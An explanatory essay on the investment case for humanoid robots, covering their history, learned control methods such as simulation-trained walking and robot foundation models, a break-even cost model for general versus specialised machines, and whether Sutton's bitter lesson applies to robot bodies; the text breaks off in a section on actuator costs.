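# Why humanoid robots attract investment: the case for a general-purpose body, the bitter lesson applied to hardware, and the objections

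## Humanoid robots and the alternatives to them

A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms and roughly human proportions. Some walk on two legs and others roll on a wheeled base. Universities and companies have built them since the 1970s, mostly for research and for show. In the past few years, investors have put billions of dollars into firms that hope to sell them as general-purpose robots, which an owner can move from one task to another by changing only the software.

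The established alternative to humanoid robots is specialised automation, meaning machines, fixtures and robot cells that engineers design for one task or a few similar ones. Backers of humanoids think one general body can replace many of these machines. They argue partly by analogy with software, where general learning methods displaced hand-built programs. The computer scientist Rich Sutton named this pattern the bitter lesson in 2019.

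### Four kinds of machine

The fixed industrial arm is the oldest competitor. Joseph Engelberger and George Devol showed the first one, the Unimate, at a Chicago trade show in 1961. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade body, uses the international standard's definition of an industrial robot, an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". The arm itself is multipurpose, but its setup ties it to one job: the tool on its wrist, the fixture that presents each part in the same place, and the program written for a part in that position. Inside such a cell an arm is fast, strong and exact, but without a camera it will miss a part that has shifted by a few centimetres.

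The tool at the end of a robot arm is usually simple. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that the dominant robot hand is still the parallel-jaw gripper, which dates to the mid-1960s and has two surfaces that open and close. One German supplier, Schunk, sells more than 1,000 varieties. Suction cups handle much of the rest, especially boxes and soft parcels. Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

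Wheeled mobile robots move goods across flat floors without having to balance. According to International Federation of Robotics data for 2024, they are mainly used for indoor transport in places where the public does not go. A plain transport robot has no arms, so a person or another machine has to load it. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that 117,500 transport and logistics robots were sold in 2025, or 47% of all professional service robots sold.

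A wheeled humanoid has a torso and two arms on a wheeled base. It can reach a shelf or workbench at human height and hold an object in one hand while it works with the other. It also stays standing if the power fails, but it cannot climb stairs or high kerbs.

Legs are meant to remove that last limit. Boston Dynamics, the American firm behind the Atlas humanoid, says it favoured legs so that its robots could cross unknown and difficult ground, and that a human form is useful in a world designed for people. Sangbae Kim, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes the aim as "multipurpose mobile manipulation", meaning going almost anywhere and handling almost anything without hurting anyone. The drawback is that a legged robot must balance at every moment, and it still can't go everywhere. For Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small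 Stuff?* (2026), a reporter asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics and Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, whether their robots could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. "Not reliably," Hurst said. Kuindersma did not think the problem was totally solved either.

Most legged humanoids working today do one job, much like the machines they might replace. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* lists several: Agility's Digit carries warehouse totes, the American company Figure's robots work on assembly lines, and the Chinese firm UBTECH's Walker S2 lifts loads on production lines and swaps its own battery. The International Federation of Robotics counts about 7,000 sales of full-size humanoids (taller than 140 centimetres) in 2025. It adds that most current applications remain specialised and often need a person to control the robot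 remotely (teleoperation).

### How learned control works

A robot's controller is the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands, many times a second. Engineers used to write it by hand. For walking, they described the robot with simplified equations, treating a leg as an upside-down pendulum, and calculated each movement from those. For tasks involving contact, they programmed an arm to move as if it were attached to a spring and shock absorber. An arm drawing on a whiteboard would have a soft spring toward the board, to avoid crushing the marker, and a stiff one along the surface, to keep the line straight. As Kuindersma told Quanta Magazine, these methods require a lot of knowledge about the robot, the surroundings and the task. They suit a machine that does one thing. Learned control replaces much of the hand-written code with a neural network that learns its behaviour from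 practice or examples.

Learning by practice has worked best for walking and balance. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts the network so that high-scoring actions become more likely. A real humanoid would break before it had fallen often enough to learn, so training happens in a physics simulator. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Amazon trained a network in 15 minutes by running thousands of simulated robots in parallel on a single graphics card. The reward increased when a robot matched a commanded speed and turning rate and stayed on its feet, and decreased when it leaned, crossed its feet or jerked its joints. Fewer than ten such terms were enough, while earlier work often used more than 20. An attempt ended as soon as any part of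 the robot other than a foot touched the ground. A fifth of the commands were for zero speed, so that the robot also learned to stand still.

A controller that works in a simulator can still fail on a real floor, because simulators never exactly reproduce friction, soft materials or lighting. Roboticists call this mismatch the reality gap. The standard remedy is to train the controller across many variations of the simulation, so that it has a fair chance of working on a real robot. Seo and colleagues varied the simulated robots' mass, the friction of the ground and the delay before each command took effect, and shoved the robots every few seconds. Their controller ran on two real humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. With more computing power, they used the same method to train the G1 to perform a dance of over two minutes.

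The dance also required retargeting, a common step in this field that converts recorded human motion into motions a given robot can make, since no robot has quite a person's joints or limb lengths. *MimicAll* (2026) retargeted 64 motion recordings to 4,096 simulated body variants from 16 families of humanoid and trained one shared controller for all of them. On a separate set of motions, the controller's success rate at following them for thirty seconds was 98.3% on bodies used in training and 93.5% on new variants from the same families. So a walking controller need not be specific to one exact body, although every body in that experiment was a humanoid.

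Hands are harder to train this way, because simulators handle cloth, food and packaging poorly. Developers therefore rely on examples, many of which come from teleoperation. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's description of the usual method. An operator either moves one copy of a robot while a second copy matches it, or wears a virtual-reality headset and steers the robot with hand controllers. The operator repeats a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times, and a neural network then learns to imitate the recordings. The method suits folding towels and T-shirts. A towel can bunch up in too many ways for hand-written rules to cover, but folding one needs only a pinch and little force, and tolerates errors of a centimetre or more. Holson also says the recordings usually lack the force at the wrists, fine control of separate fingers and any sense of touch.

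This kind of imitation teaches a robot one skill at a time. A robot foundation model is a large network, trained on broad data, that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. The aim is for one network to learn many skills. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example from the company Physical Intelligence. Its developers started with an existing model of about 4 billion adjustable parameters that had already learned to relate pictures to text. They added a network of 860 million parameters, called the "action expert", to produce movements. At each step, the system receives camera images, the current angles of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "clean the kitchen", and produces a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out part of the sequence, then the system uses new camera images to produce the next one.

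Training adjusts the parameters, θ, to make the recorded movements as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_{\theta}\left(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t\right)\right]$$

Here *D* is the collection of recordings, *o* is what the robot sensed over the last *T* steps, *a* is its movements over the next *H* steps, and *C* is the instruction and anything else in the prompt. The controller, π, assigns a probability to each possible sequence of movements, given *o* and *C*.

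Human operators may demonstrate the same task in different ways. If one picks up a mug by the handle and another by the rim, a network that averages the two will close its gripper somewhere in between. The action expert generates its movements by flow matching, a method that can represent several distinct ways of doing a task and choose among them. Ai and colleagues also label each recording with its speed, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and where the robot made a mistake. The model can then learn even from clumsy or failed attempts, and at run time the prompt specifies a fast, high-quality episode without mistakes.

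Developers usually divide training into pretraining and post-training. Pretraining uses broad data, which for π0.7 included recordings from many robots, internet material and video filmed from the point of view of a person doing a task. Post-training then adapts the model to a particular robot and set of tasks. The balance between the two strongly affects the economics of a general-purpose robot, since a machine that needs weeks of new demonstrations for each job is not very general, whatever its shape. Ai and colleagues write that earlier models often struggled without post-training, even on instructions from their own training. They report that π0.7 made espresso, folded laundry and peeled vegetables with no post-training for those tasks.

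### From WABOT-1 to the electric Atlas

The choice between general-purpose and specialized machines is about as old as humanoid robots themselves. Waseda University in Tokyo started its WABOT project in 1970 and finished WABOT-1 in 1973. The university's *WABOT* describes a full-scale machine that walked, carried objects in hands with touch sensors and conversed in Japanese. Its makers estimated that it had the mental faculty of a one-and-a-half-year-old child. Their next robot, WABOT-2, read sheet music and played the organ, and they classed it as a "specialist robot", unlike the versatile WABOT-1.

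Honda, the Japanese carmaker, began developing walking robots in 1986. Its first, a pair of legs called the E0, took 15 seconds per step, according to Honda's *History of Robotics Development*. Ten years later, its P2 walked stably and climbed stairs without an external power supply. In 2000 Honda introduced ASIMO, the small white robot that made humanoids famous. Honda's *What We Learned From ASIMO* reports that all units together took 33.26 million steps and covered 7,907 kilometres over more than 20 years. ASIMO could keep its balance when someone bumped into it, but Honda's engineers could not settle what would happen if it fell where children were standing, and they judged that a fully autonomous walking robot needed much more research. They turned to other ways of moving, such as the balls and wheels of a guide robot they tested at Narita airport.

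In an interview published in March 2022, Takahide Yoshiike, who worked for years on ASIMO's legs, said Honda would stop pursuing ASIMO as a complete package and develop hands and legs separately, because separate functions could be useful sooner (reissued in Honda's *P2, the origin of ASIMO, recognized globally as a milestone*, 2026). That same month, ASIMO gave its last demonstration at the Tokyo science museum Miraikan, after more than 15,000 of them, according to Miraikan's *About the End of Demonstrations by Humanoid Robot ASIMO*.

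Boston Dynamics built Atlas for a competition run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military and wanted robots that could help after disasters. DARPA (2013) introduced a 330-pound (150-kilogram) robot with 28 hydraulic joints and called it "essentially a physical shell" for software that the competing teams would write. A tether supplied its power and linked it to a human operator, according to DARPA's *Atlas Robot Debuts*. By 2015 it carried its own power. The next version, which IEEE Spectrum covered in 2016, weighed 82 kilograms and ran on a battery but still used hydraulics to move. Boston Dynamics retired the hydraulic line in April 2024, when it introduced a fully electric Atlas for industrial work. The company recalled that ten years earlier it had been "one of the only companies" making a serious research effort on humanoids.

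### What changed around 2022

Two slow developments came together. One was in actuators, the parts that make a robot move. From 2016, builders of legged robots began to replace heavy hydraulics with small electric motors of a kind Kim had pioneered at MIT. These motors give a little under impact, and the current through them indicates the force at the joint, so builders can leave out separate force sensors. They have since become cheaper and easier to buy. Kim argues that reinforcement learning solved much of the walking problem, and that these motors made it practical on real robots. He says people had tried it before, but with conventional motors "the robot just breaks" whenever the controller makes an error.

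The other development was learned control, first for the legs and then for the hands. In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced vision-language-action models, a category that includes π0.7. Carolina Parada, Google DeepMind's head of robotics, gives the example of a robot that is told "I'm thirsty" and works out that it should find a drink and pick it up, steps that engineers would previously have coded by hand.

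In *Figure vs Apptronik vs Agility Robotics*, the market researcher Jan-Erik Asplund places the turning point around 2022 and 2023. He credits the type of AI behind chatbots, and better motors, sensors and cameras from the car and consumer-electronics industries. The date is approximate, since the motors were already several years old. The combination gave investors a plausible route from a robot that can walk to one that can do useful work, which Honda had lacked. Asplund puts Figure's valuation at $39 billion and that of Skild AI, which makes a "robot brain" for many kinds of body, at $14 billion, while the humanoid business still has minimal revenue.

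Figure and other humanoid makers are betting that a single human-shaped body under learned control can do work that people do now, in places already built for people, and so replace many separate machines. Skild AI and Physical Intelligence are betting instead on a general model that can run arms, wheeled robots and humanoids alike. Many roboticists would make neither bet. Sceptics such as Brooks, whose own company sells wheeled warehouse robots, argue that humanoids are decades from the dexterity needed to do people's work and that industry is better off for now with machines designed for the job.

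## The case for one human-shaped robot that does many jobs

Brett Adcock founded Figure in California in 2022. The company came out of secrecy in March 2023, and Adcock published a "master plan" on its website. Entrepreneur's *Figure Humanoid Robot Startup Comes Out of Stealth* (2023) lists its three steps: build a complete electromechanical humanoid, get it to handle objects as people do, and bring such robots into the workforce. Adcock expected this to require billions of dollars, and thought manual labour would eventually become optional.

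Figure, which makes two-legged robots, describes on its website a future in which humanoids are "the universal interface in the physical world". They would start with company jobs that are unsafe, unpleasant or hard to fill, then move on to homes, care of the elderly and even construction on other planets. The company concedes that nobody has yet made a commercial success of humanoids, and it expects the work to take decades. *'We Will See Billions of Humanoids On The Planet In Our Lifetime'* (Kanchwala, 2025) attributes the prediction in its title to Adcock.

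The commercial case starts with a shortage of workers. "There's not enough people doing these jobs, so the market's massive," Adcock told the Associated Press in a story Fortune carried (2023). Investors also cite this shortage. In *Figure*, a study from the research arm of the venture capital firm Contrary, Zou, Parikh and Segal (2025) count 1.2 million more job openings than available workers in the United States in March 2025. They also expect the number of Americans over 65 to grow by 47% to 82 million by 2050, and many of them to need help at home.

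A labour shortage is a reason to automate by any means available, though, including wheeled carts and fixed arms. The case for a human-shaped machine needs further arguments, and its supporters tend to run them together. RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, separates them better than most. RethinkX's *Why will the humanoid form dominate rather than specialized robots?* (2026) begins by granting that a wheeled cart moves boxes more efficiently than legs, and that a fixed arm welds car frames better than any human-shaped machine will. It then gives four reasons to expect humanoids to win anyway, at least for the next decade:

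- People have built the world around the human body.
- A human-shaped robot is the easiest kind to teach.
- One general-purpose body is worth more than many specialised ones once new software can retrain it instantly.
- People find the shape familiar.

Figure and the chip company Nvidia add two more arguments, one about mass production and one about a shared platform. The arguments depend on different assumptions, so some could be wrong even if others are right.

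### A world laid out for people

The most popular argument is that a human-shaped robot fits a world built for people. *Robotics Startup Figure Unveils a "Feature-Complete Electromechanical Humanoid" Assistant, Figure 01* quotes the company's version from its launch, that hands let us "open doors and use tools", while arms and legs let us climb stairs and lift boxes. Zou and colleagues quote Elon Musk, whose carmaker Tesla is developing a legged humanoid called Optimus, as saying in March 2024 that "Earth is already tailor-made for generalized humanoid robots". At the Computex trade show that June, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called humanoids the easiest robots to adapt to the world "because we built the world for us", according to the transcript in *Think in Context*. He also gave CNBC the example of a car factory, whose production lines are laid out for people, according to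 OODA Loop's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang explains why his company is making humanoid robots*.

Some robot makers arrive at the human shape by starting with the work the robot has to do. Agility Robotics says in *Humanoid Robots* that it set out to make a multi-purpose robot for human spaces, and that such a robot "ends up with a roughly humanoid configuration". It says it wasn't trying to build a machine that looks like a person. Sacra, which researches private companies, quotes a more specific version of this argument from the founder of Foundation, another humanoid maker. He says that carrying a car bumper takes two hands, and that the robot needs legs because a wheeled one would take longer to turn with the bumper. By then, he says, a designer would have to try hard to make it *not* look like a humanoid.

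Some steps in that argument are stronger than others. Handling the bumper does take two arms, but the case for legs over wheels is weaker, because some wheeled bases can turn on the spot or roll sideways. The general argument about fit is also uneven. It covers four features: hands that suit tools, arms that reach shelves, a frame narrow enough for doorways, and legs for stairs. A wheeled humanoid has all of these except the legs, and on a flat factory floor it loses very little without them. Legs also have to work well before they let a robot reach new places, and today's are not yet reliable on every staircase.

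### Leaving the site as it is

Another argument is that a humanoid could cost less to install. Specialised automation usually requires changes to the workplace, such as new fixtures, conveyors and guards, which RethinkX calls slow and expensive. A robot that fits an existing job could take over a workstation without these changes. The owner could try one robot at one station, and move it elsewhere if the trial failed or the product changed. Foundation wants to begin with dangerous factory jobs in which nearly the whole workforce leaves within one or two years. Zou and colleagues describe Figure's robots moving materials and testing batteries at BotQ, the company's own factory, so that it can raise output "without rigid conveyors or costly retooling".

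How much this saves depends on how much the site still has to change. Some changes are small. Figure's third robot, Figure 03, charges through coils in its feet, and the company says it can run almost continuously if it can step onto a charging mat during the job. Making the site safe could cost far more. Zou and colleagues note that mobile robots that must actively balance bring risks for which there are no well-defined standards. If the owner has to fence off the robot's working area, they will be building something close to a conventional robot cell.

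The argument also applies mainly to existing buildings. In the same Computex keynote, Huang showed planners at the electronics manufacturer Foxconn designing a new factory's floor layout and production lines in simulation. A planner with an empty floor can make room for whatever machines are cheapest, and has less reason to pay for a robot that can work in a layout made for people.

### New jobs through software

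People specialise because retraining for a new occupation takes months or years. RethinkX argues that robots don't need to specialise, because software updates could let the same robot work in a factory one day, a kitchen the next and a construction site the day after. That robot would be useful for far more of its life than a machine that can do only one of those jobs.

RethinkX makes this conditional on instant retraining. There has been progress towards that. Zou and colleagues describe an early 2024 demonstration in which Figure's first robot made coffee after 10 hours of training. A year later, Figure reported that robots running Helix, its vision-language-action model, could pick up thousands of objects that were new to them, in response to spoken commands. π0.7's results without post-training are further evidence of progress.

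Still, a paying customer needs more than a successful demonstration. Someone has to show that the robot can do the customer's particular job at the required speed, with few enough errors, all day and near people. Better software may reduce the cost of showing this but is unlikely to eliminate it. Software also can't give a hand more strength or a sense of touch, so the hardware has to be good enough for every job from the start. Adcock seems to regard the software as the main obstacle. Metatrends' *Figure's General Purpose Robot* reports his estimate that Figure could ship a billion robots today if the AI were fully general-purpose.

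Figure has also changed its view of how its robots will become general-purpose. In 2023 Adcock told New Atlas, in *High-tech renaissance man Brett Adcock on Figure's humanoid robots*, that the robots would start with indoor tasks that vary little and keep them away from customers. They would then spread to hundreds and ultimately thousands of applications, reaching the home after commercial work. He compared this to self-driving cars, which handled motorways before cities. But in 2025 *Introducing Figure 03* presented a robot designed for the home, with soft textiles over foam padding. Figure reasoned that a robot able to cope with the variety of a home could also do the widest possible range of commercial work. The new plan requires the company to solve much of the hard problem before the easy jobs benefit, instead of using simple jobs to fund the development of a general robot.

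### One design in large numbers

Figure 03 also illustrates the argument from mass production. Figure made most parts of its previous robot by cutting them with computer-controlled machines, which is slow but needs no special moulds. For Figure 03 it switched largely to die-casting, injection moulding and stamping, which need expensive tooling up front but then make each extra part cheap. The company says each robot now costs "dramatically less to build", though it gives no number, and that the economics improve with volume. BotQ's first production line can make up to 12,000 robots a year, and Figure aims to make 100,000 over four years.

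Tooling on that scale only makes sense if many customers will buy the same body. Generality matters so much to the manufacturer because warehouses, car plants and households have different needs but together might support one production line.

Industrial arms and wheeled bases are also mass-produced, and they already sell in far larger numbers than humanoids. But setting up each arm for its job has no economies of scale, so a general-purpose robot gains most if it removes that work. Cheap mass-produced joints and motors are less of an advantage, since makers of simpler machines can use them too.

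### A shared platform

A platform here means a product that other companies build on, as app developers do with a phone. Figure's stated aim in 2023 was a robot that could be "iterated on like an iPhone", according to Fortune, and Adcock told New Atlas that Figure was "probably a platform business". If many customers own the same kind of robot, it becomes worthwhile for developers to write skills for it and for suppliers to make parts. More skills and cheaper parts then attract more customers.

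Humanoid robot makers lack suppliers. Adcock complained in 2023 that he could find no good off-the-shelf actuators, control software or middleware (the software that connects a robot's components). By the time of Figure 03, his company was designing its own actuators, batteries, sensors, structures and electronics, and recruiting suppliers for the individual components.

Nvidia is trying to build a more open platform. At Computex in 2026 it introduced a reference humanoid, a complete standard robot for others to use as a starting point. It combines the H2, an almost six-foot (1.8-metre) body from the Chinese firm Unitree, with Nvidia's computers and its Isaac GR00T development software (ICTbusiness, 2026). One purpose is to remove barriers to academic research. Unitree's version, the H2 Plus, was due to go on sale in late 2026, according to Fierce Sensors. A laboratory that buys one can start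 working on software without first designing a robot, and can compare its results with those of other laboratories that use the same machine.

The two companies want different kinds of platform. Figure keeps its most important parts and its AI in-house, so outside suppliers and developers gain little from its growth unless it opens the robot up to them. Nvidia sells components to everyone and does not need humanoids to prevail over other robots. In his 2024 keynote, Huang listed separate Nvidia platforms for robotic factories and warehouses, for robots that manipulate things, for robots that move, and for humanoids. Developers may well build on the same computers and models while robot bodies continue to vary, in which case the platform argument would give little support to the human shape.

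### People as a source of training data

Another argument is that human-shaped robots have more data to learn from. Unlike the other arguments, it depends on learned control. Robots need examples to learn, and people produce examples of physical work all day. RethinkX lists three ways to collect them: video of people doing tasks, teleoperation, and sensors that people wear while they work. In each case the person is using human tools in a human space. Huang said at Computex that there is more data for training humanoids than for training other robots "because we have the same physique". Figure says it wants its robots to "learn directly from people".

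Robots already at work are a second source of training data, which grows with sales. In 2023 Adcock planned to put robots into warehouses, record what they sensed and did, and use the recordings to train a larger fleet. He called teleoperation a way to get started, but thought it too hard to scale for everyday operations. Figure 03 can upload terabytes of data wirelessly for training. When every robot has the same body, a recording from one can train the rest without retargeting. A fleet of identical wheeled robots or fixed arms would have that advantage too.

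The claim about human data is more specific to humanoids, but it depends on a similar shape being enough for skills to carry over from people to robots. A video shows where a hand went but not how hard it pressed, and no robot hand moves quite like a person's. The mixed training data for π0.7 suggests that robots of other shapes can also use some of the same human data. Nvidia's GR00T project, which aims to build general models for humanoids, does not rely on human movement alone. It combines internet data, simulation and recordings from real robots because each has limitations, according to Sequoia Capital's *Jim Fan on Nvidia’s Embodied AI Lab and Jensen Huang’s Prediction*. Experiments are needed to show how much the human shape helps.

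RethinkX's remaining reason, familiarity, is weaker. RethinkX says people would rather work beside a human-shaped helper than a crab-like or many-armed machine, and that designers can draw on their own experience of having a human body. Familiarity might matter in a home, but businesses already buy large numbers of transport robots that don't look human. RethinkX itself expects other familiar shapes to follow, such as robot dogs for security and robot mules for hauling.

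### How many jobs make a general robot worthwhile

Adcock told New Atlas that the robot will be costly and that Figure has to spread that cost over many tasks. If it could only do warehouse work, he said, it would be very expensive and would sell in small numbers.

Suppose a company spends *G* on developing a general-purpose robot. It then spends *a* on adapting the robot to each new task, and *c* on building each copy. The alternative is a special machine for every task, which costs *F* to engineer and *s* per copy. There are *N* tasks, and each needs *q* machines. The total costs are:

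$$\text{general: } G + N(a + qc) \qquad\qquad \text{special: } N(F + qs)$$

The general robot is cheaper when

$$N > \frac{G}{F - a - q(c - s)}$$

The denominator is the saving on each task, which is the engineering cost that the general robot avoids minus the extra cost of its more complicated hardware. If that saving is zero or negative, the general robot never catches up, however many tasks it can do.

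This example uses hypothetical values of *G* = $1 billion, *F* = $500,000, *a* = $50,000, *c* = $100,000 and *s* = $50,000. The scale of *G* is realistic. Intel Capital's *Figure Exceeds $1B in Series C Funding at $39B Post-Money Valuation* (2025) reports that Figure secured more than $1 billion in one funding round. With two machines per task, the general robot saves $350,000 a task and becomes cheaper overall after about 2,860 tasks. This result changes sharply with the number of machines each task needs.

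| Machines per task (*q*) | Saving per task | Tasks needed to break even | General robots built by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 2 | $350,000 | about 2,860 | about 5,700 |
| 5 | $200,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| 8 | $50,000 | 20,000 | 160,000 |
| 9 or more | none | never | – |

So the thesis is about many different tasks that each need only a few machines. Welding car bodies is the opposite case, because a carmaker can spread the engineering cost over many identical robots. Better targets are jobs such as feeding an unusual part into one machine at one plant, where designing special equipment would cost much more than the equipment itself. A target of 2,860 such tasks is demanding, because most legged humanoids at work today do one job each. Building the 5,700 robots is less daunting, because BotQ's first line could make more than twice that many in a year.

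The arguments for humanoids can be read as claims about the terms in this formula. Mass production lowers *c*. If the general robot cost no more to build than the special machine, the number of machines per task would stop mattering, and the general robot would break even at about 2,220 tasks. The case is stronger if the general robot can work in an unmodified site, because this avoids costs that belong in *F*. Better software lowers *a*, but the gain is small. With two machines per task, cutting the cost of adaptation from $50,000 to $5,000 only lowers the break-even to about 2,530 tasks. Raising it to $300,000 increases the break-even to 10,000 tasks, and at $400,000 the general robot never breaks even.

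The basic formula leaves out sharing and speed, which could matter as much. If each general robot can cover two tasks at different times of day, the owner needs half as many robots. With the same prices, that also brings the break-even to about 2,220 tasks, however many machines each task needs. If the general robot works at half the pace of a special machine, the owner needs twice as many, and the break-even with *q* = 2 rises to about 6,670 tasks. At a third of the pace, it never breaks even. Figure's first robot moved boxes at about a sixth of human speed in a February 2024 video, though a year later the company was showing its successor handling packages at what Zou and colleagues call human-like speed.

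Factories often leave low-volume tasks to workers because special machinery would cost too much, so a robot has to be cheaper than the worker as well as the machine. The formula also doesn't account for the robot's shape. A pair of general-purpose arms on wheels could have the same low cost of adaptation and a smaller *c*. To justify its extra parts, a legged humanoid has to do tasks that the wheeled robot can't, or learn tasks more cheaply.

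### How long the advantage might last

RethinkX expects humanoids to dominate for "at least the next decade", but accepts that the human shape may be temporary. It writes that once there are enough robots and the AI is mature, specialised designs that aren't human-shaped "may start to make sense again for many applications". It adds that a robot for a flat, single-storey warehouse may already be cheaper on wheels.

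The concession follows from RethinkX's own reasons. Human training data matters most while robots still have a lot to learn, and a mature model might need only a little practice to control an unfamiliar body. The advantage of fitting into existing buildings and using existing equipment shrinks as owners replace them. General-purpose robots would still be valuable, but by then they could come in several shapes.

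This limits the time investors have to earn back part of their money. Figure talks of decades of work, while RethinkX is confident in the human form for roughly one decade. Moulds and production lines for a particular body have to pay for themselves while customers still want that body, whereas software that can move to another body could keep its value for longer. Adcock said much the same about his own company in 2023, telling New Atlas that "in the limit this is basically an AI business."

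## Does the bitter lesson apply to robot bodies?

If a humanoid company is basically an AI business, as Adcock suggests, investors can look to the history of AI for some idea of which approach will win. The best-known account of that history is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a blog post by a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton wrote about programs and did not mention robot bodies, so extending his argument to hardware requires premises that his own argument didn't need.

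### Sutton's argument

Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin. The two methods he means are search, in which a program works through enormous numbers of possible moves or answers, and learning, in which it adjusts itself to fit data or its own experience. Both can use ever more computation. He argues that they eventually outperform methods that build in what people know about the problem.

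Sutton's premise is that the cost of computation falls exponentially. If it halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten. Researchers usually plan as if their computers will stay the same, which would make adding human knowledge almost the only way to improve a program. But soon after a typical project ends, far more computation becomes available, and programs that can use it outperform those that can't. Sutton grants that adding knowledge and using more computation need not conflict. In practice, though, they compete for researchers' time, and hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

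Sutton gives four examples. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go programs succeeded in a similar way 20 years later, but also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Early vision programs looked for edges and simple shapes. Sutton writes that modern networks keep only a few assumptions, including convolution, which scans the same small pattern detectors across the whole image.

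He sees a pattern in these cases. Researchers build knowledge into their programs, which always helps in the short term but in the long run plateaus and even holds back progress. The breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, scaling up computation through search and learning.

Roboticists have particular reason to distrust hand-written knowledge, because people are poor at writing down rules for skills they use without thinking. *Software and Hardware for General Robots* (2020) begins with Moravec's paradox, the observation that AI systems manage chess fairly easily but struggle with crawling and grasping, which one-year-olds can do.

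### From programs to bodies

The hardware version of the argument is a reconstruction from several writers, none of whom sets out the whole of it. It goes like this:

1. An engineer who designs a gripper for one part, or a fixture to hold that part at an exact angle, is putting knowledge of the task into metal. The gripper and fixture correspond to the hand-coded rules in Sutton's examples.
2. This pays off at once, because the machine is fast and accurate. But a new product needs new metal, and progress in AI does nothing for a fixture.
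3. A general body is mediocre at first. It gets most of its abilities from learned control, so it improves whenever the model does.
4. As computation and data grow, the general body overtakes the special mechanisms in one task after another.

The argument centres on a choice posed by Adcock, whom Brooks quotes as saying that there could be "millions of different types of robots" for separate tasks, or one humanoid for all of them. Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, explains how the third step could work. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that smarter AI lets a robot work with more basic hardware. A traditional factory arm needs precise, robust parts because it has to repeat its motions exactly, but an arm that can see and correct its own errors can be much cheaper. In *Many Small Steps for Robot, One Giant Leap for Mankind*, McCormick and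 Beard describe the boldest form of the fourth step as a belief within the robotics industry that, with enough chips, models, data and researchers, robots will cross a threshold and then do whatever they are told in any room.

The argument has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that a general programmable body under learned control will beat custom mechanisms. The strong version adds that this body should be human-shaped. If the most successful design turned out to be a pair of arms on a wheeled base, the weak version could be right and the strong one wrong. That would help some robotics investors but hurt those who backed the humanoid maker Figure.

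### How robots learned to walk

Walking is the best supporting case. The humanoids in the 2015 final of DARPA's robotics challenge used hand-written control and fell over constantly. Kuindersma told Quanta Magazine that a single learned controller now handles balance, coordination and collision avoidance together, and that the old pendulum model of the leg has "just gone by the wayside". Hurst described the new method as putting a neural network in a simulation and iterating "a million times". This practice requires only computation, so developers can run more of it as computing gets cheaper, as Sutton's premise requires.

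Hurst also remembered Gill Pratt, who managed the DARPA challenge, worrying that robots would learn to walk and run before anyone understood how walking works. "In a lot of ways, we're kind of doing that," Hurst said. Pratt remembers accepting that machine learning could advance faster than formal understanding, but not being worried about it. Robots learning to walk without that understanding is the kind of success Sutton had in mind, in which the method finds a solution its designers could not have written down.

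Brooks tells the story differently. He writes that current humanoids mostly balance by a version of the zero-moment point algorithm, which is more than 50 years old, and that the large companies seem to have added reinforcement learning on top. The zero-moment point is the place on the ground where the floor's push on the feet has no tendency to tip the robot. If engineers treat the robot as a single mass at a constant height *h*, the position of that point is

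$$x_{\text{ZMP}} = x - \frac{h}{g}\,\ddot{x}$$

where *x* is the horizontal position of the mass, *ẍ* is its acceleration and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The controller plans movements that keep the point beneath the supporting foot. For a robot whose mass is centred 0.9 metres up, speeding up at 1 metre per second squared moves the point about 9 centimetres backwards, a good part of a foot's length. This is the same simplified physics as the pendulum model that Kuindersma says his field has dropped.

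Kuindersma and Hurst are better placed to know than Brooks, because both helped to build the robots in question. Brooks calls the companies "tight lipped" and is partly inferring what they do. The Amazon controller that trained in 15 minutes needed only a handful of simple rewards, which is further evidence that the older algorithm isn't necessary. Some companies may well still start from it, but even in Brooks's account, learning brought better walking and fewer falls.

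All this is strong evidence for Sutton's original claim about control. It is weaker evidence about bodies, because the learned controllers ran on the same general kind of machine as the equations they replaced. Agility's Digit robot offers more direct evidence about hardware, because motors and software replaced a special mechanism. In a comment under Brooks's essay, someone writing for Agility explains that older versions of Digit stored energy in fibreglass springs, and that control has since improved enough for the robot to produce the same springiness electrically.

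But the motors are evidence for the opposite view. Kim, who designed them for legged robots, told Quanta Magazine that "the hardware was the enabler". Learning replaced the engineers' equations for walking only after other engineers had built a body that could withstand the learned movements.

### What cheaper computing leaves out

Motors, gears and batteries do not get cheaper just because computation does. *Form Before Data*, a 2026 essay by adlrocha, puts actuators at 30% to 40% of the parts cost of a high-end humanoid. Such a robot needs 20 to 40 of them, and a single powerful actuator costs thousands of dollars.

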